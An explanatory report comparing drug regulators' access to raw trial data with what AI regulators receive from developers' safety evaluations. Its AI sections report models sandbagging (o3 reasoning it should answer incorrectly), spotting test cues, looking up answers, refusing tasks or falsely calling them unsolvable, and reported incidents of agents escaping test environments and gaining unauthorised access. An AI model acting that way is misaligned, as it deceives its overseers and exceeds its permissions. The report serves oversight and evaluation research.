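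EMA's interim report, *Proof-of-concept pilot on using data from clinical studies in medicines evaluation*, covers the first five applications, up to December 2023. Psarelli's *Submission of clinical study data at EMA* (2025) lists them by type. Two were full applications for a first authorisation, in neurology and gastroenterology. One, in endocrinology, was for a biosimilar, a close copy of an existing biological drug. The other two, in cancer and dermatology, were for changes to existing authorisations.

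EMA surveyed the participants in December 2023. 83% saw added value for assessment and decision-making in having the data when the application arrived, and 93% saw added value for choosing which trial sites to inspect. Participants thought the data helped them understand the application better and answer some questions themselves instead of sending them to the company. Inspectors expected to identify suitable sites sooner and make better use of limited staff.

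These are opinions, and respondents counted towards the 83% if they saw value in even one of five areas, including teamwork between disciplines. The published report doesn't say how many people answered. Five out of six people would produce 83%, while 93% requires at least 14 respondents. Volunteers are likely to be more enthusiastic than other assessors, and companies with untidy data had little reason to volunteer.

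The pilot had no comparison group, so the survey shows only that people who used the data liked having them. EMA could have asked one team to assess an application from the summaries and write down its questions and provisional conclusion, then given the team the datasets and recorded what changed. Even ten applications handled this way would have produced some examples of altered labels, questions or decisions.

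According to the report, the companies' data followed the SDTM and ADaM standards, and assessors found the format adequate. Many companies already prepare such files for the FDA. But few people in the European network knew the data standards well, expertise in analysis varied, and the agencies needed more statistical programmers, biostatisticians and specialists in dose modelling. The agencies also disagreed about which software to use and whether to store the data centrally.

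In the first phase, national teams and a contractor carried out analyses, but EMA's own staff did not. The report warns that a contractor may be less flexible if the timetable and list of outputs are fixed in advance. Flexibility matters because reanalysis often raises questions that nobody had planned to ask. In the invented skin trial, the analyst thought of testing different assumptions about the five missing patients only after discovering that they were missing.

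EMA found no evidence that the extra work had impaired the assessments. But the workload was light and remained so, at about one new application every three months. In a separate trial with data from animal studies, EMA had received datasets with 27 applications by December 2025 and had analysed them for 15, according to its *Network Data Steering Group (NDSG): 2025 report* (2026). Some of the other 12 may have arrived recently, so the gap is only weak evidence of a bottleneck.

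Psarelli's timetable had a final report due in late 2025 and a follow-up in late 2026, but in August 2026 EMA's page on the pilot still listed only the interim report. The steering group calls the pilot successful in its foreword and mentions early evidence that the data could speed up authorisation. EMA is preparing for routine submission of the data but has not published a count of the decisions, labels or questions that changed.

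### Japan's requirement

Japan has already made the change that Europe is planning. Its regulator, the PMDA, started pilot projects with companies' data in 2013, began accepting electronic datasets with applications in October 2016 and made them compulsory in April 2020. The pilots mainly tested whether companies could supply usable files and whether reviewers could analyse them. They are therefore better evidence that an agency can build this capacity in stages than that doing so improves its decisions.

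Japan's record also shows that agreement rates are a poor measure of the value of data. *FDA first to global follow-on* compares several regulators with the FDA, and Japan's PMDA matched the FDA least, although it is the one that demands similar datasets. Nine of the PMDA's 15 approvals used the same main trials as the FDA's but went through a standard procedure instead of an expedited one. That difference is administrative and doesn't suggest that Japanese reviewers found anything different in the data.

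### What the new EU law requires

The EU has just replaced its main pharmaceutical legislation. The European Parliament gave final approval on 25 November 2026, and the Official Journal published the new regulation and directive on 3 December. They enter into force on 23 December, and most provisions apply from December 2028, according to *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), a notice from EPTRI, a European organisation for research on children's medicines. EMA is also targeting 2028 for routine submission of patient-level data, according to the title of Pink Sheet's *EMA Eyes 2028 For US-Style Routine Submission Of Clinical Trial Raw Data*.

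Drafts of the reform differed on whether companies would have to send their data without being asked. The European Commission's original proposal envisaged submission with every first application, according to EMA's interim report. A later draft from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, required "supportive raw data" only "when requested by the competent authority".

The compromise text that the Council of the EU (2026) circulated in February dropped those words from Article 6(3) of the directive. Under it, test results must come with detailed summaries and with supportive raw data "in accordance with" two other articles, one in the directive and one in the regulation. The law firm HSF Kramer did not expect the agreed text to change before adoption (*Overview and Legislative Timeline*, 2026). Article 6(3) makes raw data part of the general requirements for an application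 but leaves the conditions to the other two articles, so it doesn't establish on its own that every application must include patient-level data.

The paragraph covers laboratory and animal tests as well as clinical studies, and it doesn't specify SDTM, ADaM or the programs that produced the company's tables. A regulator that receives datasets without the programs can still reanalyse them, but will find it harder to work out why its numbers differ from the company's.

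The summaries remain, and Article 7 requires qualified experts to write and sign them. Because the company is responsible for arranging this, an expert's signature does not replace a check by the regulator.

### Reanalysing only the contentious applications

Pilot participants thought statistical analysis was most valuable for complex applications and for drugs whose benefit-risk balance was disputed. Klinglmueller, in a presentation on the pilot's lessons, went further and said that analyses "should not be conducted routinely", although they could remove some questions and make others more precise. EMA's interim report proposes that EMA produce simple descriptive tables and charts for every application, and that assessors do deeper analysis only where certain criteria are met. Psarelli suggests that the criteria might include complexity, poor quality or a company that does not cooperate.

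This would make sensible use of scarce statisticians. If a drug has a large effect in two well-run trials, analyzing the data with another defensible method is unlikely to reverse the conclusion. When the result is borderline, the conclusion can depend on how the analysis handles a few patients.

Assessors may judge whether an application is contentious from the developer's summary, and a misleading summary can make a doubtful drug look straightforward. Suppose an agency receives 100 applications and considers 20 of them contentious. If deep reanalysis would change an important conclusion in 10% of those 20 and 2% of the other 80, it would change an average of 2 conclusions in the contentious group and 1.6 in the rest. Reanalysing only the contentious group would avoid four-fifths of the reanalyses but miss 44% of the changes. These rates are invented, and the real ones are unknown because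 EMA has not published any count.

The simple tables would reveal some problems that regulators would miss if they reanalyzed only controversial cases. In the skin trial, a standard table of missed visits would have shown the imbalance between the groups. But a table of coded side effects would not reveal that someone had coded a suicide attempt under a milder term.

An agency could therefore also reanalyze a random sample of the applications that looked uncontroversial. If it picked eight of the 80, it would expect to find a changed conclusion only about once in six years, so the sample would catch few errors directly. Over time, though, the results would show whether the agency was choosing the right applications for deeper analysis, and companies could not be sure in advance which applications would escape it. The agency would need data from every company at the time of filing, because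 a company that received a later request would know that the agency had started to look.

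## What counts as raw evidence behind an AI safety claim

A drug regulator can request patient-level data by naming two standard formats, but AI developers have no agreed package of evidence to provide. One way to work out what that package should contain is to take a single claim and ask what another person would need to reproduce its number.

Suppose a developer tests a new model on 40 computer-security tasks, such as breaking into a practice server to find a hidden string of text. The developer decided beforehand that a model that solved 40% of them could seriously help an attacker. The model solves 12 (30%), so the developer reports that it is below the danger threshold.

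### The records behind one percentage

The table lists the records behind this claim and the nearest equivalent of each in a clinical trial.

| Record | Clinical equivalent | What a reviewer could discover |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version, settings and safeguards | Formulation and dose of the drug | The developer tested a weaker model than the one it released |
| Tasks and prompts | Trial protocol | Some tasks are impossible, ambiguous or irrelevant to the danger |
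| Scaffold and tools | Equipment and procedures at the trial site | The model lacked a tool that it needed |
| Limits on computing, time and attempts | Length of treatment | Runs stopped before the model had finished |
| Transcript of every run | Case report forms and hospital charts | Why each run succeeded or failed |
| Grader's instructions and each score | Adjudication rules and decisions | The grader rejected correct answers or accepted wrong ones |
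| Excluded, interrupted and repeated runs | Dropouts and earlier database locks | The developer kept the runs that suited it |
| Analysis code | Programs behind the ADaM data and tables | The percentage does not follow from the scores |

A reviewer needs only the individual scores, the list of excluded runs and the analysis code to recompute the 30%. The other records help the reviewer judge whether the scores are right and whether they support the claim.

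A model's name alone doesn't identify exactly what was tested. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to state whether they tested the released version and which safeguards were active. Safeguards matter because a model that refuses a dangerous task gets the same zero as one that can't do it, and an attacker may find a way around the refusal. The company that hosts a model can also change how it performs, for instance by storing its parameters less precisely. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, therefore advises testers to record the host, the model version, the test settings and the exact version of the test code.

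Test software alone can change a model's score substantially. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of LLaMA 65B, an older Meta model, which scored 63.7 on a general knowledge test with one set of software and 48.8 with another. *More compute, more capability*, a post by the UK government's AI Security Institute, explains that limits on computing matter most for long tasks, where a failure may mean only that the run stopped too early.

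Transcripts show how the model reached its answer. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which AI agents (models that use tools to work through a task in many steps) found the answers to security puzzles in online blogs, or looked up a later version of the code they were supposed to write. A grader who saw only the final answers would have counted these as successes. The reviewer also needs the full instructions, because looking things up is cheating only if the task ruled it out.

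Grading errors can make an AI system look worse or better than it is. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug that underestimated the performance of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16% on one set of tasks. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks, as originally written, on a test of airline customer service. Some of those tasks presumably required leaving the airline's database unchanged, so an agent could pass them by doing nothing.

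The excluded runs are the easiest records for a developer to leave out. Testers have good reasons to discard some runs, such as those that crashed or were only for debugging. But a developer could also drop runs after seeing their scores. The International Network recommends labelling each log as a debugging, development or final run, and keeping a record of the settings tried and rejected. In the avacopan case, the equivalent record was the first database lock.

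### Six failures and a broken tool

A reviewer now reads the transcripts of the 28 tasks that the invented model failed. In six of the tasks, the network scanner never started. The model tried to start it several times, got the same error message and stopped trying.

If the reviewer excludes those six tasks, the score is 12 of 34 (35%), still below the threshold. But the reviewer is then assuming that the model would have done as well on them as on the rest. With a working tool, solving all six would have raised the score to 18 of 40 (45%), and solving four would have been enough to reach 40%. If the model had an independent 35% chance of solving each of the six, matching its success rate on the other tasks, the probability of solving at least four would be about 12%. That figure is only a rough guide, because tasks that need a network scanner may be easier or harder than the others.

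The reviewer should also read the 12 successes. Suppose the model found the solution on a website in two of them. If those two count as failures and the six faulty tasks remain excluded, the score falls to 10 of 34 (29%). The avacopan trial showed the problem with looking only for errors that push the result one way. The developer of a possibly dangerous model benefits from a low score, so it has little reason to look for broken tools. A reviewer who already suspects danger may read only the failures.

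Unlike a drug reviewer, this reviewer can repair the tool and run the tasks again. The rerun should cover every task the fault affected, including any the model solved anyway, because repeating only the failures can raise the score but not lower it. Suppose the fault affected only these six tasks, and the model now solves three of them. Adding those three to the original successes gives a score of 15 of 40 (37.5%), one task short of the threshold.

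Even with perfect tools, 40 tasks are too few for a firm conclusion. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government post, recommends reporting a confidence interval for almost every evaluation, to show how much the score might change with a different set of similar questions. For the developer's original 12 of 40, the 95% interval runs from 18% to 45%. If the threshold is meant to apply to tasks of this kind in general, the test did not rule out a success rate above 40%.

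Errors in the test environment occurred in roughly 40% of runs on two of the tests discussed in *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*. Kirgis and colleagues found flaws in 25 of the airline test's 50 tasks: nine had answer keys that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. When they excluded the flawed tasks, the share of tasks that an agent solved on all five attempts, averaged across 13 agents, rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

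These figures imply an average of about 1.6% on the excluded tasks, so removing them was bound to raise the score. The team had also begun its search for flawed tasks with those that almost every agent failed. It then checked each one by hand, so the flaws are probably real, but 40.0% is the score on a smaller test. Someone would have to repair the other 25 tasks and run them again to learn how the agents would have done on them.

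*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a different cause of low scores. The team ran 40 computer-security tasks ten times and got unexpectedly poor results. When they read some of the transcripts, they found agents that called a step too dangerous or stopped halfway. A keyword search missed many of these refusals because the models worded them so differently. The team then had a language model sort the transcripts into four categories, from full effort to outright refusal. The model's labels matched a researcher's 99% of the time.

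Sorting still required judgement. Some agents abandoned a task after claiming that it was unsolvable or that the test environment was faulty, and the team counted these cases as indirect refusals. Such a claim may be true, as it would have been in the six runs with the broken scanner, but a reviewer who received only the category labels could not check whether it was.

### Where the comparison with clinical data fails

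A reviewer with access to the same model can repeat an AI test as often as the budget allows, whereas nobody can repeat a drug trial on the same patients as if they had never taken the drug. But the new transcripts will differ from the old ones. The International Network notes that outputs vary even when testers set the usual randomness setting to zero, partly because of how the host groups requests together. A repeat run is therefore a new test. It can show that 30% was unusually low for this model, but only the original records can show whether the developer counted the original successes correctly. A repeat is also possible only if the developer kept the exact version it tested.

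Elicitation has no close equivalent in medicine. A trial protocol fixes the dose, and a pill's effect does not depend on the skill of the nurse who hands it over. A model's score depends heavily on the prompts, tools and computing time that testers give it. A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers didn't try hard enough to elicit it, and even a complete and honest set of transcripts may not show which. The record of rejected settings helps because it can show whether the score was still climbing with each new prompt when the developer stopped. If it was, a score of 30% is better understood as a minimum.

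The usual precaution against tuning a test too closely is to adjust the prompts on one set of tasks and report results on another. The International Network suggests, as a rule of thumb, reserving 20% to 30% of the tasks for the final score. With 40 tasks, that leaves between 8 and 12, which is far too few for comparing a model with a 40% threshold. Tuning on the test tasks would tend to inflate the score. That would be a serious flaw if the score were used to advertise the model, but it makes a claim that the model is below a danger threshold more cautious.

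In an ordinary drug trial, careless measurement tends to blur the difference between the groups, which hurts a company trying to show that its drug works. Carelessness in AI testing helps a developer trying to show that its model is not dangerous, because broken tools, tight limits and harsh graders all lower the model's score. The rosiglitazone safety trial had the same weakness. A reviewer of an AI danger test therefore has more reason to doubt the model's failures than its successes, though both need checking.

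AI transcripts can be more complete than medical records because they can include every command and response, not only what someone chose to write down. But a hospital keeps its charts independently of the drug company, while a developer that runs its own tests on its own computers may hold the only copy of the transcripts. Source verification would then mean comparing the transcripts with other records of the same runs, such as server logs or a cloud provider's bills. This check would be weak if the developer controlled those records too.

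### Written reasoning and awareness of the test

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text can reveal things that a score doesn't show. Kirgis and colleagues cite tests of OpenAI's o3 in which the model reasoned that doing too well on physics questions would bring a penalty, and that it should "intentionally answer incorrectly". They also describe o3 considering underperformance but then answering honestly, so someone who saw only the answer would have had no reason for concern.

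A passage like this gives the reviewer something specific to investigate. Its absence is much weaker evidence, because written reasoning is also text the model generates and need not match the process that produces the answer. Dubois and colleagues cite a paper titled *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. A reviewer should also ask whether the transcript contains the full reasoning or a summary.

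A model may behave differently if it notices clues that it is being tested, and these clues are sometimes accidental. In AgentHarm, a test of whether agents will carry out harmful requests, researchers discovered only later that error messages displayed a file path containing the word "benchmark". A reviewer with the transcripts can find such leaks and search for remarks about tests or role play. Dubois and colleagues provide an automated reader that labels each transcript as showing awareness of the test, not showing it, or unclear, and notes whether the signs appear only in the model's reasoning. They list the best way to detect such awareness as an open question. The International Network warns that a model that never mentions a test may still have recognised one.

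Even an explicit remark can be hard to interpret. Suppose that in five of its 22 remaining failures, the invented model writes that the server looks like a training exercise. It may have deliberately underperformed, or it may have failed despite full effort. Comparing its success rates with and without such comments would not show which explanation is right, because the most artificial tasks may also be the hardest. The reviewer would learn more by making those five tasks look more realistic and running them again.

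### Evidence other than test scores

Developers also support safety claims with evidence from outside fixed sets of tasks. Uplift studies, the closest of these to a clinical trial, measure how much a model helps people with a task compared with ordinary tools such as internet search. Researchers often assign participants at random. McCaslin and colleagues mention that Anthropic ran a controlled trial of how much its Claude 4 models help people acquire biological weapons and plan their use. They add that such a trial is less useful if outsiders cannot examine its methods.

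A reviewer can treat uplift data much as the FDA treats drug trial data. A reviewer who has a record for each participant can reanalyse the results with dropouts included or adjust for previous training. If the reviewer also has the participants' written answers, new experts can regrade them without knowing who used the model. Repeating the study requires new volunteers, so it costs far more than rerunning 40 automated tasks. Elicitation is a problem here too, because the result depends partly on how well the participants use the model.

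A regulator can recompute less from expert red-team reports, in which specialists probe a model for dangerous behaviour and record what they find. A second expert can reread the conversations, judge them independently and try the same prompts. But the specialists choose where to look, so there may be no total from which to calculate a rate. If they report nothing serious, it is hard to judge how much that means without knowing who they were, how long they spent and what they tried.

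Interpretability research looks for the causes of a model's behaviour in its internal activity. If a developer reports that it found no internal sign of deception, a reviewer can recompute the published figures from saved measurements and code. To try a different method, the reviewer would usually need access to the model, or a developer willing to run the reviewer's code on it. Reproducing the figures would not establish whether the measured pattern corresponds to deception.

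A developer may also ask its own staff whether a model could do a colleague's job. A reviewer can recount the answers, check how the developer worded the questions and see how many people did not reply. If only ten of 50 researchers responded and all ten said no, their agreement is weak evidence. But the reviewer has no source record to check an opinion against, and employees may have a financial interest in the model's release.

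Monitoring data from real use can reveal problems that no tester thought of. A reviewer could classify a random sample of conversations again, which would also help show how much misuse the developer's automatic filters had missed. Privacy makes this difficult, and nobody can rerun past use with the same users. In a report for the US standards agency NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) write that best practices, validated methods and common terminology for such monitoring are still at an early stage.

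### Log formats and reporting standards

The most developed format for test records comes with Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for running evaluations. *Log Files*, its logging manual, describes a log that contains the test settings, the model's usage and, for each task, the input, output, expected answer and score. A user can export the settings from a finished run and use them to start another. When a tester retries a failed run, Inspect creates a new log file and leaves the old one in place.

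When someone corrects a score with Inspect's editing function, the log keeps the original value and can record who made the change and why, which would have been useful in the avacopan case. This protects against honest confusion more than against deception, because a user can also open a log, alter its contents and save it again. A reviewer could guard against such changes by receiving a copy as soon as each run ends. By default, Inspect keeps the exact messages exchanged with the model's host only for the first few calls and for errors. If a reviewer might want to check exactly what the model received at every step, the developer has to switch on full recording before the test.

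Other software stores results differently. Batzner and colleagues counted 31 reporting formats across the results they collected, and they propose a common one with converters for three widely used testing tools, including Inspect. Their format records who ran the test, which model they used and how, the results, and the settings, including whether any are unknown. Once their public database accepts a record, nobody may overwrite it, and corrections appear separately. The prompts, outputs and scores for individual tasks go in an optional companion file, so a developer could follow the format and still supply only totals.

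Reporting standards deal with the developer's summary. STREAM has 28 criteria, refined with comments from 23 experts in government, universities, AI companies and other organisations. For full marks, a developer must say which scores would indicate a dangerous ability and whether it chose them before the test. It must also give the number of tasks used and, if it left any out, explain how it chose which to use. Other criteria cover the graders, the effort put into elicitation, the uncertainty in the results and any notable disagreement about what the results mean.

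In the 40-task example, readers of a report that met these criteria would learn how the developer set the 40% threshold and how wide the margin of error was. They might not learn about the broken scanner, because STREAM calls for one example task and answer, not every transcript. McCaslin and colleagues state that they assess only the quality of reporting, and that a report can meet the standard even if the tests it describes are badly flawed.

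The International Network's guidance goes further towards raw evidence by telling testers to keep full logs of both the model's work and any automated grader's decisions, but keeping these logs does not oblige anyone to hand them over. NIST has drafted similar practices for automated tests and took comments on them until March 2026, according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. These practices are voluntary, though a particular law may let a regulator demand certain records.

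Some of the records are unsuitable for publication. A transcript of a successful cyberattack could teach someone else to repeat it, and published test questions may end up in the training data of future models, which would spoil the test. ISED suggests giving the public a general account and letting trusted bodies such as governments see more sensitive details. Kirgis and colleagues similarly propose removing sensitive passages and giving independent testers controlled access to the transcripts. STREAM lets a developer leave hazardous details out of its public report if it shares them with an independent body, which then provides a statement for the report. Readers would need to know what that body did, since it might have recomputed the score or only confirmed that the records exist.

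## What the law lets AI regulators see and rerun

The logging and reporting standards for AI tests are voluntary, so a regulator that wants a developer's transcripts needs either the developer's agreement or a legal power to demand them. The European Union has the broadest powers. Its AI Act covers general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and AI agents. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the rules for developers of these models. American state AI laws mostly give officials summaries.

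### What the EU can demand

Article 91 lets the Commission request the documentation the Act requires a developer to draw up, or "any additional information that is necessary" for assessing compliance (text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*). It doesn't mention transcripts, individual scores or analysis code. The wording seems broad enough to include them if the AI Office can explain why it needs them, though a developer could argue that a summary is enough.

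Article 92 lets the AI Office run its own evaluation of a model to judge compliance when the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk (roughly, a large-scale danger from the most capable models). It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can then request access to the model, and its request must state the reasons, the deadline and the fines for refusal, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*.

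Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission may ask for a model's source code, its weights (the numbers that training produced), the computers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change the system while it runs. It may also ask for access to everything the developer's employees can access. The developer must not impose limits that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also set a minimum speed for the service, as slow access could prevent testers from finishing long tasks.

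The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging of the regulator's activity. Otherwise, the developer could learn which questions the regulator asks and prepare its next model for them. If the Commission hires outside experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with the developer or other developers over at least the previous 12 months.

With this access, the AI Office could take the hypothetical model that solved 12 of 40 security tasks, repair the broken network scanner and run the tasks again. To check the developer's original count, it would have to request the old records under Article 91. It would also have to suspect that such records existed. The FDA could ask ChemoCentryx almost anything about the avacopan trial, but it did not know there had been an earlier database lock.

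Article 101 of the Act does give the EU a useful deterrent, because the Commission can fine a developer for incomplete or misleading answers as well as false ones. A reply like ChemoCentryx's, which was correct about the second lock but omitted the first, would risk a fine. The maximum is 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

### How the EU has used these powers

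Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Until then, the AI Office could only engage with developers informally (Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. They went to dozens of companies (Boursorama, *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models.

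The questions became more urgent that summer, when an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The two companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. In November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents had occurred, how they had changed their safety practices, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

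Public descriptions of these requests don't mention transcripts or individual test scores, so it is unclear whether the AI Office has asked for any. They describe the office only asking questions, not carrying out an evaluation under Article 92. In an open letter covered in the same newsletter, campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament were still urging the EU to follow its requests with evaluations.

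The AI Office may lack the legal authority and the staff to examine some safety evidence. The incidents have raised doubts about whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). If it does not, the Office might have no right to the records of some of the most worrying test runs. The unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

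### Five random samples

Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary set of detailed commitments. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators will assume that a company following the Code complies with the Act, which reduces the company's paperwork. The Code's Safety and Security chapter, which applies to the most advanced models, is the only part of the EU system under which the regulator receives some raw evidence without requesting it.

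A developer that signs up must send the AI Office a Model Report for each new model. In it, the developer must describe the model and its versions and justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable. It must also identify the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and explain how it decided to go ahead. The developer must supply all test results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, and explain the tests' tasks, scoring and elicitation. It must include any available reports from outside evaluators or, if there are none, justify their absence.

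The developer must also provide "at least five, random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant model evaluation". These can be "completions, generations, and/or trajectories". The Code uses "trajectory" to mean an agent's transcript. The developer must include any trajectory that materially informs the understanding of a risk, too. If the AI Office later asks for more, the developer must provide "a sufficiently large number of random samples".

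For the 40-task test, this would mean five transcripts, which might not include any of the six with the broken scanner. The rule about informative trajectories would help only if the developer had noticed the fault and thought it important. The reviewer also could not recompute the 30% from five transcripts. The Code requires "all results" but doesn't specify whether this means a score for every task or only the totals, and it doesn't require the analysis code or a list of excluded runs.

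The developer also draws the sample. The Code gives the AI Office no part in choosing the runs and no way to confirm that they came from the complete set. As a simple remedy, the developer could submit a numbered list of every run, including the discarded ones, and the AI Office could choose runs from it. The Code does not prevent the AI Office from asking for this, though a developer might say that the request goes beyond its commitments.

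A developer must give the AI Office its Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, redacting only what national security laws require. But a developer acting in good faith may send the full report up to 15 business days late if it promptly provides an interim version. The interim version needs to contain only the justification for going ahead and any material changes to the wider risk landscape. So for about three weeks after release, the regulator may have the developer's conclusions without the test results or the samples.

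The developer must update the report if something seriously undermines its justification, such as the model getting new tools or more computing power per task. For its most capable models, the developer must normally send an update at least every six months, with a log of what changed and why. The log covers changes to the report, not to individual scores, so it would not necessarily reveal a second round of grading.

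### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. They must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

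Officials therefore receive developers' conclusions automatically. In the invented example, California would learn that the developer considered its model below the danger threshold, and perhaps that it had scored 30%. SB 53 gives the state no routine right to the transcripts or the model. The law does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The attorney general could seek the underlying records in a lawsuit over such a statement, but someone would first need a reason to doubt the summary.

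The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 came closer to the FDA's approach. Developers would have had to record their tests and results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing, and keep those records for five years after they stopped deploying the model. The state would not have received the records automatically, but they would have existed if an investigator asked for them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it much closer to California's law, which has no such record-keeping rule. The amended act is due to take effect in January 2027. It creates a new office in the state's financial regulator and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents.

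The state laws and the EU Code overlap enough that a company can use much of the same safety framework for both. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a non-profit that tests AI models, draws mainly on the Code and secondarily on other sources, including SB 53. But only the EU's AI Office is entitled to the random samples.

### The US federal government

A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the US government could examine leading models for up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But soon afterwards, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models for several weeks, and OpenAI limited a release at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues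 that this amounts to licensing in practice.

Early access lets the government run its own tests, but doesn't necessarily give it the developer's test records. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether government testers receive transcripts, a version of the model without its safeguards, or just the product that customers will use.

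Congress is considering three proposals that would replace some of these informal arrangements with law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, giving the regulator the FDA's main leverage, the ability to keep a product off the market until the evidence is good enough. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act does not itself set binding federal safety standards for developers.

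The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. They might notice an unexplained gap in a series of test runs, or hear that staff had graded a test twice, if they had the right to open logs and question staff. Evaluators who work in a company's offices for years may come to depend on its cooperation, as FDA staff arguably did while working with Biogen on aducanumab. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

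### The AI rules compared with the FDA's

| Regime | What arrives automatically | What the regulator can request | Compared with the FDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA drug review | Data on every patient, the trial reports and usually the main analysis code | Explanations, further records, inspections of trial sites | |
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | Nothing under these two articles | Documents, other necessary information, and the model itself | Weaker by default, but stronger for fresh testing |
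| EU Code of Practice | A Model Report with at least five random samples per relevant test | More random samples | Samples instead of every record, and no approval before release |
| California's SB 53 | Summaries and incident reports | No routine right to test records | Conclusions only |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Reports similar to California's | No routine right to test records | Conclusions only |
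| US voluntary framework | Early access to models, if the developer agrees | Unpublished | Some fresh testing, with unknown access to records |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Evaluators inside the company | Depends on the final text | Potentially closer access than the FDA has |

No AI regulator in the table routinely receives the equivalent of patient-level data for a whole test. The EU's legal powers come closest, and its right to operate the product goes further than the FDA's usual review, since the FDA rarely runs its own trials. But the FDA can compare the datasets from every application with the company's tables, even when no one suspects a problem, while the AI Office has to decide which developer to question and what to ask for.

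### Arguments about supplying more

Many critics want the EU to check developers' claims more actively. The November open letter objects that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies.

*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) agrees that access is necessary but doubts that it is enough. Developers decide what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, and they don't have to disclose these as decisions. The paper proposes a public classification of such choices that would make them visible without dictating them. In the 40-task test, even complete transcripts would not show why the developer set the danger threshold at 40% instead of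 25%. The Code already requires a justification and a description of the decision to proceed, but a developer could meet that requirement without listing the thresholds it considered and rejected.

Some developers already consider the rules excessive. Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, and its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said it went far beyond the scope of the Act. Google signed, but in the company's post *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025), Kent Walker warned that requirements exposing trade secrets could chill AI development in Europe.

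Trade secrets are a stronger objection to publication than to confidential review. Drug companies also have valuable secrets, and they send the FDA far more than the public sees. The EU's rules bind outside experts to confidentiality and require the Commission to assess their information security before appointing them. Security is a stronger objection to confidential review, because some transcripts are hazardous and every additional copy of a model's weights is another target for thieves. These risks are a good reason to let reviewers work on the developer's own systems, under supervision if necessary, but the developer would then control the only copy of the evidence. Security is a weak reason to send five transcripts instead of all 40 when they contain nothing hazardous.

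## Outside reviews of AI developers' own safety evidence

Some AI developers have shown outsiders evidence that no regulator routinely receives. The non-profit METR has used such evidence to review several developers' safety reports and has published detailed accounts of what it saw. METR cannot require developers to share anything, so these accounts show what a reviewer can do with the evidence they choose to share.

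### A wrong answer about training

In August 2025, Anthropic gave a small team at METR a draft report on the risk of sabotage by two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Sabotage here meant a model acting on its own in a way that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that the risk was very low but not negligible, partly because Opus 4 was unreliable on long tasks and could not dependably hide its reasoning on complex ones.

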